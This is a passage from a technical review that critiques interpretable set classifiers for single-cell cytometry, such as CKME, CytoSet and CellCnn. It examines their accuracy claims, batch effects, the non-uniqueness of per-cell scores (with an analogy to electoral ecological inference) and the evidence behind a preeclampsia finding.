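The last row suggests that HVTN is the only dataset where high accuracy requires much more than marker averages. On COVID-19, the averages alone come within 3.3 percentage points of CKME, a difference of between one and two patients, and they beat both CellCnn and CytoDx. On preeclampsia, every method scores between 56% and 64%, while labeling every woman healthy would score 52%.

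### Few patients and few cells

The standard deviations come from repeated runs on the same people, so they leave out the larger uncertainty about which patients were in the study. A classifier that gets 37 of 43 patients right (86%) could have a true accuracy from about 73% to 93%. Comparing two classifiers on the same patients can be more precise, but it requires each classifier's prediction for every patient, because two classifiers could each get 37 right and still disagree about 12 patients.

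Repeated samples from the same woman are another concern, because a flexible classifier can learn to recognise the woman instead of the disease if her samples are in both the training and test data. Shan and colleagues describe their five-fold cross-validation in terms of samples and do not mention keeping each woman's samples in one fold. The best result was 63.5%, so any overlap cannot have helped much, but it could have helped some methods more than others.

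Every method also received only 200 cells per sample. That is usually too few to include any cells from a population that makes up 0.1% of the sample, so the comparison could not test CellCnn on the rare cells it was designed to find.

The description of the set-up gives the number of cells but not whether the rival methods received herded or random ones. This matters because CKME with 200 random cells got 80.3% on HVTN, 55.5% on preeclampsia and 84.3% on COVID-19, below CytoSet on all three. If CytoSet also had random cells, it was the better classifier on HVTN by ten points, and CKME matched it only by using herding. If CytoSet had herded cells, the tie is a fair comparison of the two models.

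### What the parameter counts measure

CKME has 40 to 165 times fewer trained parameters than CytoSet. The gap is large, but smaller than the abstract implies by comparing CKME with networks that have "millions of parameters". CKME also needs its 1,000 random frequencies to compute a score. These add about 10,000 fixed numbers for 10 markers, or 30,000 for 30, which are not trained but are needed to follow the arithmetic.

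CytoDx's count of about 30 weights means that Shan and colleagues left out the pairwise products of markers. With 30 markers, including all of these products, as the software's guide does in its example, would have given 465 weights. If they still replaced the marker values with ranks, as the guide also does, the model lost the marker averages and had little other information. This might explain why it scored 14 points below plain averages on COVID-19.

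CellCnn's parameter count is harder to explain. A network with 20 filters, the most that Arvaniti and Claassen used, needs about 260 parameters for 10 markers and 660 for 30. The reported counts are 30 to 150 times higher. They also do not rise with the number of markers, since HVTN has the fewest markers and the highest count. Filters alone would need to number about 3,000 to produce the 40,700 parameters reported for HVTN. An extra layer connecting 200 units to 200 others would add 40,000 weights, but Shan and colleagues say only that they used the public implementation. If the additional weights come after pooling, the network in the table is not the simple, readable CellCnn of the original article.

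### Why a tie does not show equal expressiveness

An accuracy test measures one trained function on one group of patients, so it can miss differences in expressiveness, which is the range of functions a model can represent. CytoSet can represent rules that CKME cannot, such as "exactly one of two cell types has expanded". Suppose that an additive classifier such as CKME gets this rule wrong only for the 2% of patients in whom both types have expanded. A study of 43 patients would have a 42% chance of including none of them, in which case the two models could be equally accurate.

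The deep network also has to learn the additional rule from the training data. Each training set has about 34 patients, so it may contain one example of the exception or none. The tie is good evidence that an additive classifier was sufficient for these data at this sample size, but it doesn't show whether one would be sufficient with 5,000 patients.

More expressive models are not reliably more accurate. CellCnn with mean pooling can represent any linear function of the marker averages, yet it scored seven points lower on the COVID-19 data than a classifier that used only those averages. Its training, settings or use of 200 cells must have caused the lower score.

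### A decision tree on new patients

Legrand and colleagues found that a decision tree did about as well as a deep network. Their comparison avoids some of these problems because it had more patients and gave both models 10,000 cells per tube. Neither model was extensively tuned at that stage, since the network kept the settings from an earlier study and the tree used mostly default values.

The cytometry added information. A random forest given only the patient's age, sex and percentage of leukaemic cells had an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.62 for *NPM1* and 0.70 for *FLT3*-ITD, compared with 0.96 and 0.86 for the tree.

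Legrand and colleagues then tuned the tree and tested it on 161 other patients. The AUC was 0.90 for *NPM1* and 0.82 for *FLT3*-ITD. When the tree predicted a mutation, it was right 87% of the time for *NPM1* and 68% of the time for *FLT3*-ITD. These patients came from the same hospital in earlier years, with matching antibodies, so the test measures accuracy on data from a different period but not from a different laboratory. The deep network was not tested on these patients, so it is unknown whether it would have lost more or less accuracy than the tree.

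Legrand and colleagues also cite a study of 1,820 patients in which attention-based models reached only 0.80 for *NPM1* and 0.65 for *FLT3*-ITD. The patients and laboratories in that study were different, which can easily affect results more than the choice of model does, so these figures do not show that attention is worse than a tree.

### CytoCoSet and cytoGPNet

In 2024, *Conditional Similarity Triplets Enable Covariate-Informed Representations of Single-Cell Data* introduced CytoCoSet, a version of CytoSet that is also trained to produce similar summaries for patients who share another characteristic, such as age. Its comparison used 30 random splits of each data set into training and test samples. Natalie Stanley's laboratory worked on CytoSet, CKME and CytoCoSet, so this comparison is not independent of the earlier one.

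The clearest results come from cord blood from 42 births, 25 of them premature. CytoCoSet had an AUC of 0.92 and CytoSet 0.90, while a random forest on cluster proportions had 0.86 and CellCnn 0.83. The cluster proportions, which are readable, came fairly close to the two best deep networks and slightly ahead of CellCnn. Random Fourier features scored only 0.46, but this score doesn't measure CKME's accuracy, because CKME's linear classifier was replaced with a random forest and the pooling was apparently a maximum rather than a mean.

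The deep networks predicted poorly on the other two data sets. CytoSet had an AUC of 0.54 for predicting the course of lung cancer in 27 patients and 0.47 for predicting preeclampsia; guessing gives 0.5. CytoCoSet scored 0.62 and 0.55. CellCnn had the highest AUC on lung cancer, but its results varied widely between divisions of the data. An interpretable model that ties with CytoSet on preeclampsia may therefore be matching a network that has learned very little.

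Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) make a more independent comparison in *cytoGPNet*. Their own model compresses each cell to one number, which also depends on the other cells, and then pools the numbers with attention. The model is not additive, and they explain it afterwards by searching for the smallest set of markers that preserves its predictions. The table gives the AUC out of 100, with standard deviations over five folds, for three of their data sets.

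| | Flu vaccine response (76 people) | Lung cancer treatment response (29) | Cytomegalovirus after transplant (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| cytoGPNet | 78 ± 10 | 85 ± 34 | 90 ± 22 |
| CytoSet | 65 ± 17 | 36 ± 29 | 57 ± 31 |
| CellCnn | 58 ± 16 | 60 ± 32 | 65 ± 49 |
| Logistic regression on marker averages | 59 ± 20 | 65 ± 14 | 84 ± 18 |

The simple regression beat CytoSet and CellCnn on the two smallest data sets. On the 20 transplant patients it led CytoSet by 27 points. But the regression also had information about time, an advantage unrelated to its simplicity. All three studies took samples at two or three times, and the regression received separate averages for each time. CytoSet and CellCnn have no input for time, so Zhang and colleagues merged each person's samples into one file, and the two networks could not have learned that a marker rose between visits.

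The standard deviations also show how little data there was. With 20 patients in five folds, each test set has four people. If two are infected and two are not, the AUC can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100. The regression used 117 averages (39 markers at three times) but had only 16 patients to train on and no penalty on its weights. Its success is surprising and needs confirmation on other patients.

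When Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with half of the cells, the regression's AUC on lung cancer fell from 65 to 50.5, while CytoSet's rose from 36 to 46.5 on the same patients. Halving the cells should hardly change a marker average taken over tens of thousands of them, so very small changes in the data can evidently shift the AUC by 10 or 15 points.

Another of their data sets has 308 blood samples from 44 infants, seven per infant, each under a different condition. They report results for the 44 unstimulated samples and for all 308, which they count as 308 subjects. Samples from the same infant are not independent, so the full set does not provide 308 independent tests, and the cross-validation is sound only if all seven samples from an infant stay in the same fold.

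### Batch effects

Samples that a laboratory stains and measures together form a batch. Brightness can vary between batches because of differences in the antibodies, the operator or the instrument. In the lung cancer study, the laboratory measured blood from the same healthy person in each of three batches, and every marker differed significantly between the batches.

Averaging over more cells reduces random noise between cells but leaves a shift common to all of them unchanged. Suppose the cell score is s(x) = 2x for one marker and a new batch makes every cell brighter by 0.1. Each score rises by 0.2, and so does the mean, whether the tube contains 200 cells or 200,000. Such a shift affects both additive and deep classifiers. If most ill patients are in one batch, either type can appear accurate by detecting the batch.

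In *VoxelCoder*, Mashford, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested for this by holding out an entire study. They used 472 mass cytometry samples from nine studies to predict past cytomegalovirus infection. An autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input, first adjusts the marker values to resemble those of a reference batch. The software then divides each marker's values into low, medium and high, and computes the proportion of cells in each combination of levels for every set of three markers. Twenty markers would give 30,780 proportions.

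The encoder is readable because a biologist can understand each of these proportions. For example, the share of cells with CD3 and CD8 but low CD27 ranged from 0.3% to 29% and was strongly associated with infection. But the readout uses 500 decision trees to combine the proportions into a prediction, and few people could follow that step.

VoxelCoder had an AUC of 0.90 on the held-out study. When Harmony, a widely used alignment method, replaced the autoencoder, the same proportions gave an AUC of 0.82. This difference of 0.08 is as large as many of the differences between classifiers. However, VoxelCoder's AUC depended on which batch served as the reference. Mashford and colleagues report only that it stayed at 0.80 or above, so an unlucky choice of reference might remove the whole advantage over Harmony.

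Correcting batches too strongly can also remove real biological differences. In a separate experiment, Mashford and colleagues divided cells from the same mouse spleens into three vials and stained them with different antibody concentrations. Harmony aligned the vials well, but it reduced the measured differences between genetically distinct mice by about 49%.

The paper describes its classification as comparable to that of black-box methods, but no deep classifier was run on the 472 samples under the same conditions. The result shows that readable features can work in a new study, but not whether a deep network would have done better or a linear readout would have been enough.

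### Pretraining and architecture

Zhuang and colleagues, whose group overlaps with the VoxelCoder team, compared their transformer GPCT with CellCnn. The models had to identify which of five genes a mouse was missing, using a dataset of 72 samples in 31 batches. The researchers tested on one batch at a time and trained on the rest, so recognising a batch could not improve accuracy.

The best version of GPCT identified the right gene in 74% of the mice and had an average AUC of 0.919, clearly better than CellCnn. But this version was also trained on unlabelled samples from 6,904 other mice, whereas CellCnn was trained only on the training samples for the task. A version whose encoder was pretrained on the training samples alone performed almost as well as the best one. A third version, with attention pooling but no encoder, had results much closer to CellCnn's.

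These results do not separate the architecture from the pretraining, because both versions with an encoder had pretrained it. The results for predicting the sex of mice do separate them:

| Version of GPCT | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| No encoder | 83.8% | 0.906 |
| Encoder without pretraining | 80.2% | 0.876 |
| Encoder with pretraining | 87.0% | 0.938 |

On this task, the more expressive architecture was a disadvantage until it had learned from unlabelled cells.

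Pretraining on other mice helped most when there were very few labels. In another test on the five genes, Zhuang and colleagues gave the models one to eight labelled samples per gene. The version pretrained on thousands of other mice did as well with one sample per gene as the other version did at its best.

Pretraining does not require cells to influence one another. A network could learn from millions of unlabelled cells to encode each cell separately, and a classifier could then score each encoding with a linear layer and average the scores. This would be an additive set classifier and the obvious comparison for GPCT, but the experiment on the five genes did not include one.

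### Do the individual cells help at all?

Measuring the benefit of single-cell data requires a baseline without it, so comparing two single-cell models is not enough. *Graph neural networks learn emergent tissue properties from spatial molecular profiles* (2025) included such a baseline, a "pseudobulk" model that uses only averages over all cells. The comparison used three collections of tumour images with molecular measurements for every cell. Multiple-instance models, which use each cell's measurements separately, changed the area under the precision–recall curve by −0.012, +0.005 and −0.021 relative to the baseline. None of these differences was statistically significant.

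Models that also used the cells' positions in the tissue performed significantly better than the averages in only one of the three collections, where the difference was 0.041. The paper suggests that a few hundred images may be too few for the more complex models to show an advantage. Averaging also smooths out differences between cells that are unrelated to the label.

HVTN is a clear exception, since CKME was much more accurate there than the marker averages. The benefit of scoring cells separately therefore depends on the data set. Without the marker-average baseline, which takes minutes to run, researchers cannot tell whether their classifier found a cell population or only a general change in a protein.

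### Is there a general trade-off?

Two papers from June 2026 give opposite answers on whether interpretability reduces expressiveness. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler say that it does in their review, *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*. They call a model interpretable if a person can understand or approximate how it gets from its inputs to its output. They call one model more expressive than another if it can approximate every function that the other can. Neither definition mentions accuracy on a particular task.

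The argument is that some functions are too complicated for anyone to understand, so a model that can represent them must be hard to interpret. This is convincing for a trained model that has learned such a function. But a flexible family also contains simple functions, and training may find one of those. The review acknowledges that its chart of the trade-off between expressiveness and interpretability places types of model by judgement rather than measurement. It often advises choosing the most interpretable model that is just expressive enough for the task.

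By contrast, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, call the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability "an artefact of model design". They define interpretability relative to a particular user, who has a vocabulary of concepts and limited time to reason. A model is interpretable to this user under three conditions:

- The model and the user agree on what each concept means.
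- The output cannot change unless one of the concepts changes.
- The model combines the concepts in a way that the user can work through.

Barbiero and colleagues argue that a model can meet these conditions and still be fully expressive. As evidence, they report that language models built on their principles performed as well as equivalent opaque ones. They did not test set classifiers, and their result does not remove the proven limit on additive scores.

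The two positions conflict less over cytometry than their wording suggests, because a classifier can be readable without scoring each cell. For example, the lymphoma model that measures the gap between the proportions of kappa and lambda cells could meet all three of Barbiero and colleagues' conditions for a haematologist, since she already knows this imbalance as a concept and can calculate it in her head. The model is also more expressive than any additive model built on the same two proportions, but it doesn't give her a fixed score for each kappa cell that would mean the same thing in every patient.

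## What a per-element contribution does and does not tell

If a classifier simply averages one score per cell, the scores fully explain its prediction. Biologists usually also hope to learn about the cells from the scores, which is harder because quite different scores can give the same predictions.

### Different scores, same predictions

Suppose that A and B cells together always make up 50% of a sample, and only the split between them varies. The table shows three sets of scores and the outputs they give for two samples.

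| Score of A | Score of B | Score of other cells | Output for 30% A, 20% B | Output for 10% A, 40% B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The outputs also agree for every other split. Yet B cells are neutral in the first row, count against illness in the second and count towards it in the third. More patients would not help us choose between the rows as long as the total stays at 50%. We can only learn from the labels that an A cell scores 2 points more than a B cell, because the samples differ only in how many A cells replace B cells.

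If a function h of a single cell has the same mean c in every sample, then the scores s(x) and s(x) + h(x) − c have equal means within each sample, so sample labels cannot distinguish them. The first two rows differ by such an h, which is −1 for A and B cells and +1 for the others, with c = 0.

Few real populations have a perfectly constant total, but even without one, a small study does not determine the weights uniquely. CKME has 2,000 weights and a constant term, so with 80 training samples there are at least 1,921 independent ways to change these numbers without changing any training output. Most of these changes would alter the predictions for new patients, so a larger study would rule many of them out.

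### The same problem in elections

Political scientists know this problem as ecological inference, which means estimating how groups of people behave from averages over areas. A county reports its total votes but not how each racial group voted. Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, write a candidate's share of the vote in a county as

Y = X₁B₁ + … + X_K·B_K,

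where X_k is group k's share of the voters and B_k is the unknown fraction of that group who chose the candidate. An additive set classifier has the same form, with cell types as the groups and scores in place of the B_k.

A regression of Y on the group shares recovers the average B_k if each group's behaviour is unrelated to the make-up and size of its county, and if the make-up varies enough from county to county. The A and B example fails the second condition because the total of A and B never varies. Estimates of how men and women vote are unstable for a similar reason, since nearly every area is about half male.

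The 1968 presidential election shows what happens when the first condition fails. In North Carolina, the segregationist George Wallace did better in counties with more Black residents. A regression would suggest that Black voters supported him, but in a survey of the former Confederate states only 0.3% of Black voters said they had. His support came from White voters and was strongest among those in counties with more Black residents. Something similar could happen in a blood sample. If harmless bystander cells multiply in ill patients, and the panel lacks the marker that would distinguish diseased cells from healthy ones, the classifier will give the high scores to the bystanders.

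Kuriwaki and McCartan also tested several methods on election data with known answers. All the methods tended to exaggerate how differently racial groups voted and to underestimate how many people split their vote between parties. In a simulation with 20 precincts, a simple regression was almost exactly right until they added one unusual precinct, which moved the estimate more than 40 percentage points from the truth. Many cytometry studies have only a few dozen patients, so one unusual patient could have a comparable effect on a cell type's score.

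In *Understanding the 2016 US Presidential Election using ecological inference and distribution regression*, Flaxman, Sutherland and colleagues (2016) used a model very much like CKME. The elements were about 9.2 million people in census data, and the samples were 979 regions. They averaged the features of the people in each region, including random Fourier features, and fitted a penalised regression from these averages to the election results. To estimate how women voted, they averaged the features over the women alone and applied the same regression. This is like using CKME to classify a tube that contains only one type of cell.

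Most of their estimates look plausible, such as 56% support for Clinton among women who chose one of the two main candidates. But the model put support for Trump at 93% among veterans with a service-connected disability, which is hard to believe. These veterans are a small minority in every region, so the estimate extrapolates far beyond any region in the data. The score of a rare cell type can be wrong for the same reason.

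*Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) explains that additional assumptions are unavoidable because the averages alone do not determine the group means. Some assumptions are fairly modest, such as those in *Monotone Ecological Inference* (2025), which narrows the range of possible answers by assuming only the signs of certain associations. In the A and B example, a biologist who was sure that neither B cells nor the other cells are evidence against illness could rule out every answer except the first row.

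The comparison with voting does not hold for every diagnosis. Every voter voted for somebody, so ecological inference has a true answer even when nobody can find it. A leukaemic cell also has a true label, but it is unclear what it would mean for a single T cell to be "preeclamptic".

### How the penalty picks one answer

Training still returns only one set of scores, and which one depends on the penalty on the weights. Suppose each type's score is a weight plus a constant b, and the penalty does not apply to b, as is usual. To produce the outputs in the table, A's weight must be 2 more than B's, and b makes up the rest of each score.

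- A penalty on squared weights gives A a weight of 1, B a weight of −1 and the other cells 0. A and B share the credit equally.
- A penalty on absolute weights has no preference between (2, 0, 0), (0, −2, 0) and the mixtures of the two. The software may therefore report A cells as a sign of illness or B cells as a sign of health, depending on details of the algorithm.

CKME's SVM normally has a squared penalty, which gives a weight of about zero to a population with the same share in every sample, provided that it doesn't resemble the other populations. But Shan and colleagues include b in every cell's score. In this example b is 0.5, so the "other" cells would seem to count towards illness although their share never changes. Comparing a cell's score with b is therefore safer than comparing it with zero.

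Additive models of features have the same problem. These models add up one function per input, such as f₁(age) + f₂(blood pressure). Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, review what happens when the inputs are related, so that some function h₁ of the first is approximately equal to some function h₂ of the second. For any number Δ,

(f₁ + Δh₁) + (f₂ − Δh₂) ≈ f₁ + f₂,

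so the data hardly distinguish the two versions. Statisticians call this concurvity. In one simulation, a model that used the three features with a direct effect on the outcome had a test error of 0.528. A second model replaced one of the three with a related feature that had no direct effect, and its error was 0.539. The standard deviations were about 0.01, so accuracy was a poor guide to which explanation was right. The review suggests showing experts several models that predict about equally well instead of just one.

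### What would test the scores

The easiest way to test a per-element contribution is to retrain the classifier on different subsets of the patients. In *Label Stability in Multiple Instance Learning* (2017), Cheplygina, Sørensen and colleagues trained each of their classifiers ten times, each time on a random 80% of the training samples. All ten versions of one classifier classified a test scan of a lung with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as diseased, but they differed in which of the scan's 50 regions they labeled diseased. Several regions with visible emphysema changed label between versions, and all ten versions labeled another such region healthy. Across five data sets, the most accurate classifier was often not the most stable.

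Simple agreement can make a classifier look more stable than it is, because most elements are usually negative. Suppose two versions of a classifier label the same 50 regions. Both call 10 regions diseased and 30 healthy, and each calls 5 regions diseased that the other calls healthy. They agree on 40 of the 50 regions, or 80%. Cheplygina and colleagues therefore prefer to divide the number of regions that both versions call diseased by the number that at least one calls diseased, which gives 10/20, or 50%.

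Stable scores can still be arbitrary. In the A and B example, a squared penalty produces the weights 1, −1 and 0 however often an analyst resamples the patients. To test for arbitrariness, the analyst could also change the penalty or the kernel, or retrain with B cells forced to have the same score as the "other" cells. In this example, forcing the scores to be equal would not reduce accuracy, which would show that the classifier did not need a negative score for B.

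Cells with their own labels provide a more direct test. Arvaniti and Claassen had these for leukaemia because they had added the blasts to the healthy marrow themselves. For a mutation such as *NPM1*, a laboratory could sort the high-scoring cells from the low-scoring ones and sequence both groups. This requires flow cytometry, since a mass cytometer destroys the cells it measures. Labelled cells can also reveal what a classifier has missed. *Rethinking Multiple Instance Learning* (2024) points out that a classifier trained on set labels can label a set correctly by recognising only one easy positive element. Training then does little to make it learn the others, so a low score is weak evidence that a population is irrelevant.

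Another proposed test would give no new information about an additive model. *Robust Multi-instance Learning with Stable Instances* (2019) adds a candidate element to many negative samples and records how often the classifier changes its label. The test is meant to distinguish dogs from the grass that often surrounds them in photographs labelled "dog". In a mean-pooled additive classifier, adding a cell x to n others changes the output by (s(x) − f)/(n + 1), where f is the previous output. The scores determine the test's result, so the test cannot show whether the scores are right.

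### An exact score with an unreadable reason

Even if a cell's score is unique and correct, a biologist may not be able to tell why the cell received it. In CKME the score is a weighted sum of 2,000 waves, each of which depends on all the markers. The review *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* distinguishes between understanding a model's structure and connecting it to knowledge of the subject, and notes that it is fairly common to have only the understanding of structure. CKME's averaging step is easy to understand, but its score function needs further work before an immunologist can interpret it.

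Shan and colleagues group the selected cells of all samples into ten clusters and give each cluster a score. They also compute gradients, which show how a small change in each marker would affect the score at a cluster's centre. Finally, they map the cells in two dimensions with t-SNE, which places similar cells close together, and colour each cell by its score.

The gradients can suggest hypotheses. At the centre of the cluster of classical monocytes, lowering CD14 and raising CD16, a shift towards another monocyte subtype, would make a sample look more preeclamptic. But a gradient describes how the score changes only near the point where it is computed. In the earlier example with two frequencies, the score has a slope of 4 at x = 0, yet a cell with x = 3 scores lower than one with x = 0. For 30 markers and γ = 1, a typical wave goes from peak to trough over a distance of about 0.6 in marker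 space, so the gradient at a cluster's centre may be of little use for predicting the score of a cell that differs substantially from it.

The maps show two women with preeclampsia and two healthy women, none of whom were in the training data. A region of memory CD4 T cells has high scores in the women with preeclampsia and low scores in the healthy women. CKME scores each cell using only that cell's markers, so the cells in this region must differ between the women even though the map puts them in the same place. Shan and colleagues found a clear difference in the protein p38. This is a good use of the scores, but they compared only four women and chose the marker after looking at the map, so the result can only suggest what to test next.

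### Do cluster scores preserve the meaning of cell scores?

A cluster's score can be the average of its cells' scores or the score of its centre. These two scores can differ because the score function is nonlinear. Across the ten clusters, Shan and colleagues found that they had correlations of 0.98 for COVID-19, 0.82 for HVTN and 0.77 for preeclampsia. They take this as evidence that the scores are semantically meaningful.

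The correlations mainly measure how smooth the score is within a cluster. The COVID-19 model used γ = 8 and the other two used γ = 1, so its waves were nearly three times as long. If the cells of a cluster vary around its centre with a standard deviation of 0.3 on each of 30 markers, averaging over the cluster shrinks a typical wave to about 84% of its height when γ = 8 but to 26% when γ = 1. This alone could explain why COVID-19 had the highest correlation. A model trained on randomly shuffled labels might well pass the same test if its score function were smooth enough. Ten clusters are also very few for a correlation. If they were independent, the 95% confidence interval for preeclampsia would run from about 0.26 to 0.94.

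In the second, more informative check, Shan and colleagues predicted each sample's label from the proportions of cells in the ten clusters, multiplied by the cluster scores. They compared this with a linear model fitted directly to the proportions, and with scores from MELD, which estimates how much more likely each cell is under one condition than the other.

| Accuracy (%) | HVTN | Preeclampsia | COVID-19 |
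|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted linear model | 78.7 | 56.6 | 76.9 |
| CKME, scores of cluster centres | 76.5 | 60.6 | 77.9 |
| CKME, average scores of clusters | 74.5 | 60.8 | 76.2 |
| MELD, average scores of clusters | 64.5 | 59.6 | 59.2 |
| Full CKME | 90.7 | 63.5 | 86.4 |

Although CKME was not trained on clusters, its cluster scores work about as well as weights fitted for the purpose, which is evidence that the scores carry over to groups of cells. But replacing the cells' own scores with cluster averages lowers performance by 16 points on HVTN and 10 on COVID-19. The ten cluster scores therefore describe a noticeably worse classifier than the one that made the predictions. On COVID-19, the cluster-based classifier does even worse than plain marker averages, which reached 83.1%.

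Averaging the scores of all cells in a cluster hides differences among those cells. Suppose a cluster makes up 20% of every sample, and its cells' scores average +1 in ill people and −1 in healthy people. The cluster contributes +0.2 or −0.2 to the output, which may decide the prediction. If the data contain equal numbers of ill and healthy people, the cluster's overall average is zero, so a list of cluster averages would make it look irrelevant.

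### The finding in preeclampsia

To check the scores against biology, Shan and colleagues picked the cluster with the most negative score (−8.74) in the preeclampsia data. Its cells were naive CD4 T cells with high levels of the signalling protein MAPKAPK2. As expected from the negative score, these cells made up a larger share of samples from healthy women than of samples from women with preeclampsia (p = 0.038). The researchers describe this finding as consistent with earlier work.

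The p-value is weaker evidence than it appears. If none of ten independent clusters differed between the groups, at least one would still have a p-value of 0.038 or lower about 32% of the time. This cluster was chosen by a score trained on the same labels, which can have much the same effect as choosing it for its p-value. The test also compared samples rather than women, so the p-value is too low if several samples from one woman were counted as independent.

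The earlier work is not independent either. CKME was trained on data that Han, Ghaemi and colleagues produced in *Differential Dynamics of the Maternal Immune System in Healthy Pregnancy and Preeclampsia* (2019), so both results come from the same 23 women. Agreement shows that CKME can recover a pattern that manual gating had found in these data, but it does not show that the pattern exists in other women.

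The two findings also differ in substance. Han and colleagues measured the average MAPKAPK2 signal across all naive CD4 T cells in two blood samples, taken around weeks 11 and 25, and found that the change between samples differed between the groups. They did not report that these cells were less common in preeclampsia. Cell frequencies predicted preeclampsia much less well than signalling did, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.65 compared with 0.80 to 0.92. The findings are compatible, since a weaker signal would move cells out of a cluster defined partly by high MAPKAPK2. But CKME classifies one sample at a time, so it cannot measure a change between two visits, which may partly explain why it was right only 63.5% of the time. Even an exact explanation of its predictions therefore explains many wrong ones.

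Evidence from other women is limited. *Maternal—Fetal rejection reactions are unconstrained in preeclamptic women* reports a significant shift towards memory CD4 T cells in preeclampsia. This fits CKME's scores, which are positive for memory CD4 cells and negative for naive ones, but those women were at term and already had symptoms. Shan and colleagues also cite studies that found more monocytes in preeclampsia, which fits the positive score for the monocyte cluster. MAPKAPK2 seems to have no independent support. *Systemic immune dysregulation in hypertensive disorders of pregnancy persists years after delivery* counts only one mass cytometry study among those that examined the immune system before delivery. *Early prediction and longitudinal modeling of preeclampsia from multiomics* found that seven of the eight main immune features from Han and colleagues correlated with a prediction from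 proteins and metabolites, but it tested this in a subset of the same cohort.

The clusters' scores may not be separate findings. T cells change from naive to memory when they meet their target. If CD4 T cells make up a steady share of the blood, more memory cells means fewer naive ones, and we can't tell from the labels whether the memory cells indicate illness or the naive cells indicate health. Three of the five clusters that Shan and colleagues highlight are CD4 T cells, one memory and two naive, so their scores could all reflect a single shift.

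### Summarising 100,000 contributions

A list of 100,000 contributions, or even the 200 that CKME keeps, needs summarising. Adding up the contributions of each cell type in one patient keeps the arithmetic exact but can hide opposing effects. For example, if half the cells of a type score +5 and half score −5, the type's total is zero.

A list of the highest-scoring cells can also mislead because those cells may account for little of the output. Suppose 200 of 100,000 cells score 20 and the rest score 0.5. The output, which is the mean score, is 0.539. The top 200 cells contribute only 0.04 of that, or about 7%, and the other 93% comes from cells not on the list.

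A doctor might instead ask for the smallest group of cells that guarantees the prediction, whatever the other cells had been. In the first toy sample of 1,000 cells, 200 A cells score +3, 100 B cells score −2 and the other 700 score 0, and a positive output means illness. If every cell outside the group could have been a B cell, the smallest such group has 701 cells, made up of all 200 A cells and 501 of the cells that score 0. By contrast, turning 80 A cells into B cells is enough to remove the diagnosis.

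*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) studies how much computation these two questions require for additive models of features. Both are easy once the lowest and highest values of each component function are known. These values can be found quickly for smooth functions built from low-degree polynomials. For neural networks or boosted trees with continuous inputs, the paper proves that the questions are at least as hard as the hardest problems in the class NP or the related class coNP. No known algorithm solves such problems quickly in every case.

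These results do not transfer directly to cells. A set classifier applies the same score function to every cell, so an analyst needs only that function's lowest and highest values, but finding even these may be difficult for a neural encoder with 30 markers. The analyst can instead use the lowest and highest scores among the observed cells. The analyst then only has to sort the scores, but the guarantee no longer covers cells whose scores fall outside the observed range.

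Bassan and colleagues also found that Shapley values are easy to compute for the model's numerical output if the features are independent and the component functions are smooth. Even then, computing them for the yes-or-no label is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logic puzzle. The label is harder because the threshold means it is no longer a sum. The output and the label also differ in the toy sample, where each A cell contributes 0.003 to the output but deleting any single cell leaves the diagnosis unchanged. If the inputs have only a few possible values, rounding the model's coefficients can make the label's Shapley values feasible to compute. All these results concern the worst case, and many actual models may be easier to explain.

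### Association and cause

A cell type can have a large score without being more or less common in ill people. Suppose that type B cells make up between 5% and 25% of a marrow sample, depending only on how much blood the sample contains. The share of type A cells exceeds the share of type B cells by 10 percentage points in healthy people and by 15 in ill people. This difference separates the groups perfectly, so a good classifier scores type A cells +1 and type B cells −1. The type B cells contribute as much as −0.25, but only to correct for the amount of blood, so their negative score does not mean that ill people have fewer of them.

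Statisticians call a variable like the share of B cells a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model may need age to judge whether a reading is high. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) notes that common explanation methods also give importance to suppressors.

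Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, propose a remedy for additive models of features. It generalises a formula for linear models, which Clark and colleagues give as

aᵢ = Cov(xᵢ, ŷ) / Var(ŷ),

where ŷ is the model's output. The formula measures how a feature varies with the output instead of how the model uses it. With the shares of cells as features, it gives 1 for A cells and 0 for B cells in the marrow example. It also removes the ambiguity in the example where A and B total 50%, because all three sets of scores have the same outputs. The result there is 0.5 for A, −0.5 for B and 0 for the others. These numbers no longer add up to the prediction, so they complement the contributions rather than replace them. Applying the formula to cell types would be simple, but it still needs testing on real cytometry data.

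A population that really differs between the groups may still play no part in causing the disease. In the preeclampsia study, the women who developed the condition had a higher average body mass index (29.4 compared with 24.5), and three of the 11 had an autoimmune disease, compared with none of the 12 controls. Either difference could affect T cells. Han and colleagues adjusted for both, and for chronic hypertension and type 2 diabetes, and eight of their ten main features remained significant. Shan and colleagues report no such adjustment for the cells that CKME selected.

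The blood samples were taken a median of 13 weeks before diagnosis, so the T-cell differences preceded it. They could still be an early effect of preeclampsia, since its placental problems begin in the first weeks of pregnancy. Finding out whether the T cells contribute to the disease would require an experiment that changes them, perhaps in animals.
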